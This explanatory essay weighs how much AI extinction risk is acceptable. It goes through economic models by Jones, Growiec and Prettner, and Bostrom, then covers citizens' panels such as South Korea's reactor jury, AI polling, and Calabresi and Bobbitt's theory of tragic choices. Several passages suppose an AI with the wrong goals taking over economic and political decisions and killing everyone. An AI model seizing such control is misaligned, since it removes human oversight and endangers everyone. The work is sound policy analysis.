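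In Jones's example, each additional year of AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of killing everyone. Jones compares the two using the value of a statistical life, about $10 million for an American with 40 years left. That makes a year of life worth $250,000, or about six times what an average American consumes in a year. The 1 percent risk is therefore as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain, so the planner runs the AI. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption. The planner stops when it is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the risk then offsets the whole gain.

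How much risk the planner accepts depends on how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, a common assumption, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. On Jones's scale, welfare is 6 today and reaches 10 once consumption has risen about 55-fold, which takes 40 years. The chance of surviving those 40 years is 67 percent, so expected welfare is about 6.7. That is more than today's 6, so the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction.

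A small change in the assumptions reverses this result. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, it is equivalent to losing 12 percent of consumption, which is more than the gain of 10 percent, so the planner never switches the AI on.

Risk aversion matters as much. Economists measure it with a coefficient that equals 1 for logarithmic utility. At a coefficient of 2, welfare on the same scale is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. Welfare is 6 today and cannot exceed 7, however much consumption grows. The planner then stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a 4 percent risk of extinction. At a coefficient of 3, the planner accepts a risk of about 2 percent. At 1 or below, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics assumes a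 coefficient above 1.

### Living to 200

In a second model, Jones also assumes that AI halves the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. He replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at launch. Without AI, consumption still grows by 2 percent a year. The table uses Jones's formulas with a risk aversion of 2.

| Future | Welfare score | Highest tolerable risk |
|---|---|---|
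| No advanced AI | 325 | – |
| AI brings 10% growth | 342 | 4.9% |
| AI brings infinite consumption | 350 | 7.1% |
| 10% growth, death rate halved | 458 | 29.0% |
| Infinite consumption, death rate halved | 467 | 30.4% |

In Jones's model, infinite consumption adds only 25 points of welfare, because people who consume as much as Americans do are already close to the most welfare that consumption can provide. Halving the death rate through better medicine adds more than 100, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra dollars do. A planner who would accept about a 5 percent risk of extinction for infinite consumption alone would accept 29 percent for infinite consumption and a halved death rate together.

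### The economics of p(doom)

AI researchers use "p(doom)" for the chance that AI leads to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how large a p(doom) a planner would accept. They argue that growth of 20 to 30 percent a year would require AI to take over the main economic and political decisions, since people would be too slow. In their model, everyone dies at once if the AI's goals are wrong when it takes over, and otherwise consumption grows at 30 percent a year in the main case, compared with 1.75 percent without a takeover. The planner discounts the future at 3 percent a year.

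| Risk aversion | Highest tolerable chance of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 45% |
| 1.5 (main case) | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner consider risk aversion values above 1 realistic. They include lower values partly because the few people who decide whether to launch may be unusually willing to gamble. Estimates of risk aversion describe how individuals treat money, and Growiec and Prettner concede that it is not obvious how these estimates relate to a gamble with humanity's survival.

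The main case also depends heavily on how far above subsistence people are assumed to live. The model measures consumption as a multiple of the minimum a person needs to survive, and the published results can be reproduced only if people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, roughly as if someone could live on a dollar a year. People that far above subsistence would gain almost nothing from more money. With a risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 times a year's consumption. Jones's figure, based on the value of a statistical life, is six. Using six in the same formula raises the tolerable risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent.

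Growiec and Prettner note that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the chance of doom at roughly 10 to 25 percent. A risk limit of 0.28 percent would rule out a launch on any of those estimates, while a limit of 16 percent would allow one on the lower estimates but not the higher ones.

Growiec and Prettner also consider delayed disasters. If extinction were certain, the planner in their main case would accept it only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. If the danger kept rising with consumption, the planner would never build the AI.

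#### What avoidance is worth

The paper also estimates how much people would pay to remove the risk, using logarithmic utility, which mostly avoids the problem with subsistence. To eliminate a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever. That is less extreme than it sounds, because consumption is growing by 30 percent a year, and people left with an eighth of it would be back at today's level within seven years. But the estimate assumes that the payment would bring complete safety, which no one can currently offer.

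Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, gets more modest figures. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4 percent of its GDP to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, that value could justify spending 5 percent of GDP a year, if the spending worked. In most of the cases Jones modeled, it was worthwhile to spend at least 1 percent of GDP a year, about $300 billion for the United States, even with no weight on future generations.

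The case for spending more on safety is stronger than the case for any particular cutoff. Planners who disagree about whether a 5 percent risk is tolerable can still agree that reducing it to 4 percent is worth a great deal.

### Bostrom's patient

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who spent much of his career warning about human extinction, begins *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) by counting only years of life. He compares building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to risky heart surgery. A patient who refuses the operation will die of the disease. Likewise, 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine can stop ageing.

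In the simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. A superintelligence that works as intended would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, raising life expectancy to about 1,400 years. Launching it lengthens the expected life of people now alive as long as the risk of extinction is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would still be 33 percent.

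Bostrom's 97 percent is the level of risk at which a launch stops lengthening expected lifespans, if the only choice is between launching now and never launching. He doesn't offer it as a limit for policy, and he writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions."

In the fuller models, the planner can wait while research makes AI safer. Suppose the risk is 50 percent today and falls by a twentieth of its current level each year. Waiting one year cuts it by 2.5 percentage points. About 2.5 percent of people die during that year, but on average half of them would have died in an immediate launch, so waiting adds only 1.25 points to expected deaths. Waiting is worthwhile at first. By Bostrom's formula, the gain from waiting stops exceeding the loss after about nine years, and the planner launches with a 32 percent chance of killing everyone.

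Bostrom then adds a discount rate, a better quality of life after the launch, and a preference for a few certain decades of life over a gamble on centuries. In the later models, safety research progresses fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to launch, because they can then study the system itself. In many cases, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years. If tests can show how dangerous the system is, the planner should launch or wait depending on the results rather than fix a date in advance.

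People of different ages would choose different launch dates. In the example above, someone with five years left to live does best with an immediate launch, at a 50 percent risk, while someone with 70 years left does best by waiting about 17 years, until the risk falls to 21 percent. Bostrom accepts that these conflicts exist and thinks giving priority to the worst off would favor an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose.

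### People not yet born

Bostrom's paper considers only people alive now and leaves future generations for later work. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, objects strongly to this choice. He worries that policymakers will act on the results without noticing that they exclude future generations.

The exclusion matters because the simple model treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies the same as a launch that is certain to kill 97 percent of people. Bostrom says in a footnote that his probability could also stand for the expected share of the population killed. Most people would surely regard the second launch as mass murder, yet it would leave survivors who could have children. Jones's planner also treats the two cases the same. Jones admits that many people judge extinction to be worse than an equal risk of death for each person,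 and that counting it as worse could lower the cutoffs.

Giving future people more weight does not always make the planner more cautious. In Jones's model with infinite consumption and a risk aversion of 2, a planner who discounts the future less tolerates a 3.1 percent extinction risk instead of 7.1 percent if AI brings only wealth. If AI also halves the death rate, the same planner tolerates 91 percent, because each later generation would live longer too. The 91 percent figure depends on valuing a future with longer lives far more than one with ordinary lives. Someone who thinks the main loss in extinction is that there would be no more people will not accept that risk to make people's lives longer.

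Others argue that faster progress is safer in the long run. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) reason in *Existential Risk and Growth* that if each stage of technology carries a yearly danger, a society that passes through it faster is exposed for less time. A yearly risk of 0.2 percent adds up to nearly 10 percent over 50 years, but only about 5 percent over 25. Richer societies also spend more on safety. The argument works for dangers that last as long as a technology is in use, such as those from nuclear arsenals. It is much weaker when the danger comes from taking the step itself, such as launching a superintelligence, where the paper finds that the effect of speed is ambiguous.

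### A safer route to the same benefits

The basic formula compares launching AI with never having it, so it counts every benefit AI could bring in favor of the risky launch. If a slower route would bring nearly the same benefits, the planner should compare the launch with that route instead. In the table from Jones's second model, a future of infinite consumption and long life scored 467 and justified a 30 percent risk. Suppose a delay would lower that score to 458 but cut the risk to 5 percent. The slower route would then score 435 on average, and the immediate launch would be better only if its risk were below about 7 percent.

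Jones's larger cutoffs also depend on less dangerous AI systems being unable to provide the same medical gains. If those systems could halve the death rate, the planner would accept only the small risks that greater wealth alone can justify. Bostrom agrees that effective anti-ageing treatments developed without superintelligence could make it worthwhile to wait much longer before building it.

How much a delay would improve safety is uncertain. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a leading lab whose computing power quadruples every year. The lab can devote all its computing power to safety research at first. As its supply grows, it can follow its original development path with a smaller share and keep the rest on safety. In a scenario where developing at full speed brings a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, this strategy leaves an 8 percent chance and delays no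 milestone by more than a year, even at the lowest research productivity at which it works. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of the AI services they would have had over five years.

Those numbers come from one group's judgments about AI, and nobody has measured how much safety a month of research produces. If research is less than about 57 percent as productive as in Gan's central estimate, no policy can both keep the monthly risk under the model's ceiling and meet the deadline. Still, asking whether a 75 percent risk is worth taking can be misleading when a year's delay might remove most of it.

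Bostrom replies that real pauses can go wrong. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programs, or a pause might become permanent. There may also be no one in a position to choose an alternative to a fast launch. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when the market is large enough, companies race to build human-level AI even though they expect success to leave them worse off. A planner's cutoff has no effect on these companies unless a government enforces it.

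### The taxi passenger

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) opens with a thought experiment in which you and your two closest relatives are in a taxi when a drawbridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström observes that the driver at least asked, whereas Altman had not asked the world's eight billion people before deciding whether to release GPT-5.

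The example is weaker as an argument about how much risk to accept, because five minutes is a trivial gain. If one of the relatives were bleeding to death and the hospital were across the canal, the passenger might well tell the driver to jump, and Bostrom thinks humanity is in that position. Häggström's point that the driver should ask first holds in both cases, because a passenger with a dying relative would be just as outraged if the driver jumped without asking.

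People's personal limits on extinction risk vary widely. Häggström cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who set his at 2 percent and called this limit the "Faust parameter". Häggström points out that if each new model is allowed a 2 percent risk, humanity is more likely than not to be extinct after 35 releases. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) takes the rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit for AI that threatens the species. Price's figure ignores the benefits of AI, and a rate per flight is hard to apply to a single launch.

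In Jones's model, such disagreement would persist even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose people with a risk aversion of 2 are offered the AI with 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk. Someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at 2.5 times annual consumption, so the risk is equivalent to losing 2.5 percent of consumption and is well worth taking. Someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13 times, so the risk is equivalent to losing 13 percent and is not worth taking. Jones also worries, as quoted in SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, that the entrepreneurs who build AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person.

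A planner could average these people's preferences, but that would not mean that those who would have refused had consented. The planner is also hypothetical, so whoever chooses the discount rate and the level of risk aversion makes the decision for everyone else, and readers can easily miss that choice in a table of results. The FRONTIER Act would have evaluators weigh benefits against catastrophic risk, but it does not settle any of these choices.

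The calculations are more useful for testing an argument than for setting a limit. A developer who says that the benefits of AI justify a 10 percent risk of extinction is claiming that a good outcome is worth at least 11 percent more than the best alternative. Others can then ask whether that margin comes from wealth or from longer lives, whether a slower route would provide most of it, and how much weight the developer gave to future people.

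Häggström accepts that requiring consent from every person on Earth would let anyone veto any large project, which would stop technical progress. He would require, at minimum, informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population. He suspects that most people would think it crazy to accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life. Polls could test this guess.

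## Asking the public: polls and citizens chosen by lot

A pollster could test Häggström's guess in a week, but respondents would have spent only a minute or two on the question. In 2017 South Korea gave several hundred citizens a month to decide about a dangerous technology, and the president promised in advance to follow their decision.

### A month to decide on two reactors

Moon Jae-in won the presidency in May 2017 after pledging to scrap two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, under construction near Ulsan. The builders had already spent 1.6 trillion won ($1.4 billion) and finished about 30 percent of the work (Jung, 2017, *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead*). Moon paused construction in July and left the decision to a panel of citizens drawn by lot. A nine-member committee ran the process. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power could each strike names from the list of candidates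 for the committee (Huang, Chen and Park, 2021, *Democratic innovations as a party tool*).

*공론화위원회 발전방안 연구* (주, 이 and 박, 2019) describes how the committee recruited the panel. Callers surveyed 20,006 people by telephone, calling some numbers back up to 14 times, and paid each respondent 5,000 won (about $4). Between 5,000 and 6,000 were willing to join the panel. The committee sorted them into 30 groups by sex, age and opinion of the reactors, and drew 500 at random. Of these, 478 came to the opening session and 471 stayed to the end.

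According to Participedia, an online library of cases of public participation, the committee mailed each panel member a 70-page book with a chapter by each side. Half the copies had the chapters in the opposite order, so that neither side always came first. Nuclear experts checked the book's numbers but not its other claims. Members also watched online lectures and sent in questions, and then spent three days together in October. In each of four sessions, the two sides gave presentations, groups of nine or ten people talked for an hour, and experts answered the groups' questions. The committee calculated that every member had put in at least 36 hours.

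It asked for their opinion of the reactors several times:

| | Finish them | Cancel them | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| First telephone survey | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% |
| Start of the final weekend | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% |
| End of the weekend | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% |
| Final question, with no "undecided" option | 59.5% | 40.5% | – |

At the start, 57 percent of people with an opinion wanted to finish the reactors, and between 59 and 60 percent did in every later survey. The month mainly helped undecided people make up their minds, and they split much as the others had. Some groups shifted more than the totals did, and support for finishing grew most among people in their 20s and 30s.

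The committee also asked about nuclear power in general, and 53.2 percent wanted the country to rely on it less, 35.5 percent wanted no change and 9.7 percent wanted more. Moon accepted both answers within days. Work on the two reactors resumed after a pause that had cost about 100 billion won, and he kept his policy of planning no others. World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision* quotes him thanking the committee for "making the difficult choices on behalf of the people".

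### What the critics said

Huang and colleagues interviewed activists and academics involved in the dispute and concluded that the government had controlled the process from the start. It asked the panel about two reactors instead of asking whether the country should use nuclear power at all. It refused a request from environmental groups to give extra weight to young people and residents near the plants. It also chose a three-month timetable that would not delay its long-term electricity plan. Some critics thought Moon had used the panel to drop a campaign promise without taking the blame. The Dissolve's *nuclear twins born out of a wrong question* argued that a president who wins an election on a pledge should carry it out.

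A separate verification committee, whose findings 주 and colleagues summarize, examined the panel. People willing to serve differed from those who were not in income and political views, and the sorting by age, sex and opinion did not correct for that. The two sides argued over facts for so long that the book arrived late, leaving members less time to read it. A few people did most of the talking in the small groups. Ten people sharing an hour equally would get only six minutes each, and every group spent some of that time agreeing on its questions. The committee advised governments to treat such results as evidence for a decision, not as the decision itself. The members were more satisfied than the committee, and 90.4 percent called the process fair.

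The second vote has held up less well than the first. The Korean Nuclear Society, which represents people in the field, complained that Moon was basing national policy on the views of 471 people. In the telephone survey of 20,006 people, support for keeping or expanding nuclear power had exceeded support for cutting it by 4.8 percentage points. The panel had also spent most of its time on the two reactors rather than the country's energy supply. In a government poll in January 2026, 70 percent of South Koreans wanted planned new reactors to go ahead, according to Asia Economy's *Ministry Releases Results of Nationwide Public Opinion Survey*.

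### What polls ask about AI

Polls on AI mostly measure how people feel about it. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll from September in which 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Gallup found in 2025 that 80 percent of Americans wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed development.

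The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, came closer to asking about an acceptable level of risk. In its 2025 poll, 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. But the question set no limit on how much doubt could remain for an AI to count as "proven safe".

None of these polls asked what probability of catastrophe people would accept, and no major poll in 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so.

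High figures for concern do not mean that people think about the subject much. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, draw on a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five Western countries. Around 60 percent were worried about losing control of AI, yet respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. In a separate test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, those about human extinction did worst in every demographic group, and those about jobs and children did best. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilize the public, so they tested what moves people to act rather than what people would decide after studying the issue.

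### Why a number from a poll would be fragile

Polls about how likely people think extinction is show the problems that a poll about acceptable risk would have. In the spring of 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans to choose from a scale of phrases, and estimated that 66 percent of the population thought extinction from AI was "not at all likely". In June it asked for a percentage chance by 2100. The average answer was 26 percent, the median was 15 percent, and the most common was about 1 percent. A government could defend using any of these three as the single figure from the June poll.

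Averages cause even more trouble when the answers are tiny. Suppose nine people would accept a 1-in-a-million chance of catastrophe and a tenth would accept 1 in 10. Their average is about 1 percent, which is 10,000 times what nearly all of them said. The median answer avoids this problem, but it depends heavily on whether people can tell very small probabilities apart. In 1999 the economists James Hammitt and John Graham reviewed surveys on what people would pay to reduce small risks, and found that the sums rarely rose in proportion to the risk removed. Someone who thinks of both 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million as "very unlikely" may give either answer, though the second limit is a hundred times stricter. Hammitt and Graham, working with Phaedra Corso, later found that people answered more consistently when they saw the risks drawn as dots.

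Wording matters too. People would probably set a higher limit if the question mentioned a cure for cancer than if it mentioned only the danger. Respondents also lose nothing by choosing a strict limit. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking even researchers for probabilities of catastrophe, because a single figure hides how unsure they are.

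People also have no experience of an AI catastrophe to draw on, whereas drivers have some sense of how dangerous roads are. More than a third of the Koreans had no opinion about the reactors when first asked by telephone, but almost all of them had one a month later. A one-off poll has to record such people as undecided or push them to guess.

### What experts told Oxford

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford University's AI governance initiative, asked people who work on AI policy who should set the limits. In 2024, 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society responded, rating statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

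| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

The experts also wanted the public to have some input, but rated it lower (0.66) than input from AI companies (1.12) or academics (1.43). Some warned that most people lack the technical knowledge to contribute much.

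They gave similar, mild support to expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis as ways to set a limit on risk. They were neutral about Starr's method, which infers acceptable risk from the dangers people already live with. They favored something like the three bands that Britain uses for nuclear plants. But they had no collective view on whether a model that exceeds the limit must stay off the market (the average was 0.00), mainly because they do not trust current risk estimates.

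The survey came with a "public consultation" of six open questions on an OECD website. Anyone could answer, but only 45 people did. Twelve of them stressed expert assessment as a way to set thresholds and eight stressed consulting the public. Eleven recommended the paper on risk thresholds by Koessler and colleagues, which few members of the general public have read, and at least three had also taken the expert survey. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Why deliberative polling?* had warned in 2017 that online forums attract lobbyists and people with strong feelings.

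Leaving the public out would probably change the level of risk judged acceptable. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in 2024, and 9 percent thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 percent of the British public in a 2023 survey. Only 3 percent of the researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry, but each could name just one, so the figure does not measure how many take the danger seriously.

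### Panels on AI

Citizens have deliberated about AI several times, with much weaker mandates than the Korean panel. In November 2023 the British group Connected by Data brought 11 members of the public to events around the government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. The participants recommended giving citizens a central role in governing AI, but the government had not promised to respond. In early 2024 Belgium, which then chaired the EU's Council of Ministers, invited 60 people chosen by lot to spend three weekends on the future of AI in Europe. The European Parliament passed the AI Act before they finished.

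Companies have also consulted the public. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University had about 1,500 people in four countries discuss how chatbots should behave. That year Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and trained an experimental model on the results. Anthropic later added one principle, on respecting disability rights, to the rules for a released model, Claude 3 Sonnet. In both cases the company chose the question and was free to ignore the answer. None of these groups was asked how much catastrophic risk is acceptable.

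### What selection by lot can justify

The draw for a citizens' panel gives people a temporary job, unlike a draft lottery, which exposes them to danger. Panel members need no campaign money and have no seat to defend, and a company cannot lobby them before the draw because nobody knows who they will be. They can still be influenced through the material they read. In Korea, the state nuclear company wanted its own president to give the closing presentation for its side. The committee resisted, and they settled the matter only hours before the session.

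A panel drawn by lot also resembles the people exposed to the risk far more closely than a company board or a legislature does, but it represents only the area it is drawn from. In 2020, 81.4 percent of a panel of residents near another Korean nuclear plant, Wolseong, voted for more storage for spent fuel. Anti-nuclear groups called the result invalid because the organizers had left out the people of neighboring Ulsan, as Moon Chaeseok reported in *Review Committee "81.4% Support in Resident Vote"*. An American panel on AI would leave out about 24 of every 25 people at risk. A worldwide draw is possible. In 2021 the Global Assembly chose 100 people from around the world to deliberate on climate change, but no government had to act on their decisions.

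The larger weakness is that voters cannot remove a panel whose decision they regret. Battisti and Mannelli give life-and-death choices to elected representatives partly because representatives have democratic authority, and 471 citizens who disband after the vote have much less of it. The citizens' lack of expertise is a smaller problem. Battisti and Mannelli distinguish choosing the criteria for treatment from applying them to a patient, and only applying them requires a doctor's knowledge of the case. Citizens could likewise choose a limit on risk and leave engineers to test models against it. They would still need to understand the limit, but the Koreans managed something comparable. By the end, 68.5 percent of them could answer at least six of eight factual questions about energy. However, AI experts agree on far less than reactor experts do, so an AI panel would hear estimates of the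 same danger that differed a thousandfold.

### Advice, a place on the agenda, or the last word

Elected politicians can ignore an advisory panel. Japan's government held a deliberative poll on nuclear power in 2012, the year after the Fukushima accident. Support for using no nuclear power by 2030 rose from 32.6 percent to 46.7 percent, according to PA Times' *Energy Solutions*, so learning more about a technology does not always make people support it. The cabinet then announced that it would aim for zero in the 2030s, but it never fully adopted the plan, and the government elected that December abandoned it. Panel members may also put in less effort if they expect politicians to ignore them. *Credible Empowerment and Deliberative Participation* (Shin and Lee, 2021) compared two Korean nuclear cases and found that deliberation worked better when the participants thought the government might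 accept the result. At Shin-Kori, where President Moon had promised to accept it, 98.5 percent of those who attended the opening session came to the final weekend.

A binding panel has the strongest reason to take care, but its decision partly depends on who happens to be drawn. If 55 percent of a country would support a particular limit after a month of study, a random panel of 100 would still vote it down about one time in seven. With 471 members the chance is below 2 percent, but recruiting and housing so many people is expensive. Whatever the panel's size, its members are not answerable to voters.

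A panel can instead set the agenda by making a proposal that others must accept or reject. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalizing abortion, which politicians had avoided for decades. Parliament put the constitutional change to a referendum the next year, and two-thirds of voters approved it. For AI, a panel could propose a maximum yearly chance of catastrophe, and the law could require the legislature to vote on that figure or publish its reasons for refusing. Legislators who would never have proposed a number might approve one chosen by citizens. Like Moon, they could blame the panel if the limit proved wrong, but voters could still hold them responsible for their recorded votes.

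## Why some settlements last and others break down

Legislators who vote for a limit on risk can abandon it later. Congress has kept its 1972 promise to cover treatment for kidney failure for more than fifty years. But when its ban on cancer-causing food additives threatened saccharin, a popular sweetener, in 1977, Congress exempted it.

In *Tragic Choices*, Calabresi and Bobbitt argued that such arrangements change because every method of deciding who lives and who dies sacrifices some value that the society holds. People tolerate a method until a scandal, a lawsuit or a newspaper article makes them notice the sacrifice, and then they demand a method that respects the neglected value. The new method sacrifices something else, which people also notice after a while.

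Suppose a hospital with too few dialysis places lets a committee choose the patients, and the committee quietly prefers parents and churchgoers. A newspaper prints the committee's reasoning, readers object to anyone ranking citizens' worth, and the hospital switches to a lottery. The lottery gives a place to a man with three months to live, while a woman who could have lived for thirty years dies. The hospital replaces the lottery with a medical score, which favors people in good general health, and most of them turn out to be well off. Ten years later, someone proposes going back to a committee so that hardship can be taken into account.

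The Kirkus Reviews critic called this constant tinkering that reduces the impact of tragic choices, and complained that the book lacked a theoretical framework for the tension between values and methods.

### Testing the theory on five fields

If Calabresi and Bobbitt are right, a method should survive only while people don't notice what it sacrifices, and societies should sometimes return to methods they discarded. A method that lasts even though everyone can see what it sacrifices would be evidence against their theory. A change that improves on the old method by every standard people care about would also be evidence against it, because that would be progress rather than a cycle.

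Nobody could refute the theory if its supporters explained every long-lived arrangement by saying that its sacrifice must still be hidden. The ratings below therefore count a sacrifice as visible if official figures or well-known critics have described it.

| Settlement | Dates | What ended or sustained it | Fit with the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road deaths with no limit on the total | About a century, still in place | Most voters use cars, nobody chooses the total, and the death rate has fallen | Poor: the toll is public |
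| Experts' private judgment of blood risk | Until about 1985 | An HIV test and heated products; inquiries exposed the secrecy later | Partial |
| Near-zero infection risk from blood | Since the mid-1980s | Memory of the infections | Good: few people see what else the money could buy |
| Committees choosing dialysis patients | Early 1960s to 1972 | Federal money | Partial: selection lasted ten years after *Life* exposed it |
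| Medicare for kidney failure | Since 1972 | Patients have names, but those who lose out do not | Good |
| Organs going first to nearby patients | Decades, until 2017–20 | Lawsuits by patients elsewhere | Good: wider sharing brought its own complaints |
| Draft boards' discretion | Until 1969 | Unequal treatment, and a president who wanted reform | Good |
| Draft lottery | 1969–73 | The move to paid volunteers | Partial |
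| Volunteer army | Since 1973 | Recruits agree to serve | Poor: critics have long described the burden on poorer families |
| Published safety goals for reactors and aircraft parts | Since 1986 for reactors, longer for aircraft | Few people suffer the harm that the goals permit | Poor: the numbers are public |

The military draft comes closest to a true cycle. The United States held draft lotteries in 1917 and 1940, gave local boards wide discretion for much of the Vietnam War, returned to a lottery in 1969, and then switched to paid volunteers. The boards' discretion allowed prejudice to affect decisions, the lottery ignored differences in hardship, and relying on pay puts more of the danger on people with fewer choices.

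Roads are a hard case for the theory because the government publishes the death toll every year. A defender could reply that the choice is still hidden, since no official ever has to approve the total. That reply is reasonable, but it doesn't explain the nuclear safety goals. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published both the number and its reasons in 1986, and the goals have stood for forty years. They allow so little harm that hardly anyone has had a reason to object, and no American reactor has had a severe accident since. A public limit can apparently last if it is strict and people have little reason to doubt that operators meet it.

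### What breaks a settlement

Identifiable victims are not enough to break down a settlement. The dialysis patients in Seattle and the lung patient in New York could also point to a decision, made by a committee or written into a rule. People killed on American roads are identifiable too, but their families can blame only a driver and perhaps a carmaker, because nobody chose the number of deaths.

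Lawsuits succeeded quickly where existing law protected the value that the allocation method sacrificed. Federal regulations discouraged ranking organ patients by where they lived, so the New York patient's lawsuit led to a new rule for allocating lungs within days. The men who challenged the 1969 draft lottery lost because the law required only randomness in the ordinary sense.

Scandals over secrecy usually came too late to end the practice they exposed. When a journalist published the French transfusion centre's minutes in 1991, France had already been testing donated blood for HIV for six years. But the scandals strongly influenced what followed, including the near-zero risk standard and the Canadian Red Cross's loss of control over the blood supply.

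New technology resolved these conflicts most fully. Heated clotting products protected patients from HIV with little disruption to their treatment, a kind of progress that the cycling theory does not predict. Public funding ended the need to choose among dialysis patients, but it did not help people with other diseases. *Moral Principles and Legal Practice* (Francis, 2002), a review of a book on medical ethics, suggests that Congress's haste in funding care for kidney patients may have made universal health coverage harder to create, because lawmakers were unwilling to make another expensive promise.

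A growing gap between those who decide and those who bear the risk also weakened several settlements. Draft deferments widened the gap by sparing many better-off families, as did large plasma pools, which exposed each patient to thousands of donors while specialists kept control of the decision. The volunteer army has survived for half a century despite a very wide gap, so the gap seems to matter most when the people in danger have not agreed to the risk.

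### Rationing in the pandemic

Covid-19 tested the theory much faster, because officials had to write rationing rules before they knew whether they would need them. In early 2020, hospitals feared they would run out of ventilators. *COVID-19 and Biomedical Experts* cites a review from that time, which found that 26 American states had public guidelines for rationing them. Eleven recommended excluding some adults, in eight cases because of severe and irreversible neurological conditions.

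Alabama's 2010 criteria for rationing ventilators said that people with "severe mental retardation" or advanced dementia "may be poor candidates for ventilator support", according to *Discrimination and Bias in State Triage Protocols*. The state issued new guidelines in February 2020, but it was unclear whether parts of the old ones remained in effect. Two disability groups complained to the federal health department in March, and on March 28 its civil rights office warned hospitals that disability law still applied. On April 8 the state agreed to take the 2010 criteria off its websites and not to adopt similar exclusions or strict age cutoffs, according to HHS's *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020). Network for Public Health Law's *Legal Issues Underlying Key Decisions Regarding Scarce Resources* (2021) lists similar federal action over rules in Pennsylvania, Tennessee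 and Arizona.

In England, the dispute was over a frailty score. Over a weekend in March 2020, NICE, which writes clinical guidance for the National Health Service (NHS), published critical care advice telling doctors to assess all adults for frailty. The scale rates people partly by how much help they need in daily life, so a physically healthy autistic adult could be rated as frail. The National Autistic Society wrote to NICE on Monday, March 23. By Wednesday, NICE had told doctors not to use the score for younger people or for people with autism, learning disabilities or other stable long-term disabilities. NICE credits the concerns of patient groups for the change, while the law firm Hodge Jones & Allen credits a threatened court case.

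Officials also drafted a points system to decide who should get intensive care if the NHS ran out of room. The Independent's *Top NHS medic* reports that people under 50 got no points for age, 80-year-olds got six, and women got one point off. Frailty and existing illnesses added to the score, which would have determined what care a patient received. Officials dropped the tool on March 28 without releasing it. Stephen Powis, the NHS's medical director in England, told the public inquiry that they dropped it mainly because the peak was approaching, so hospitals would not need it. Powis also thought the tool might look too simplistic and feared a bad public reaction.

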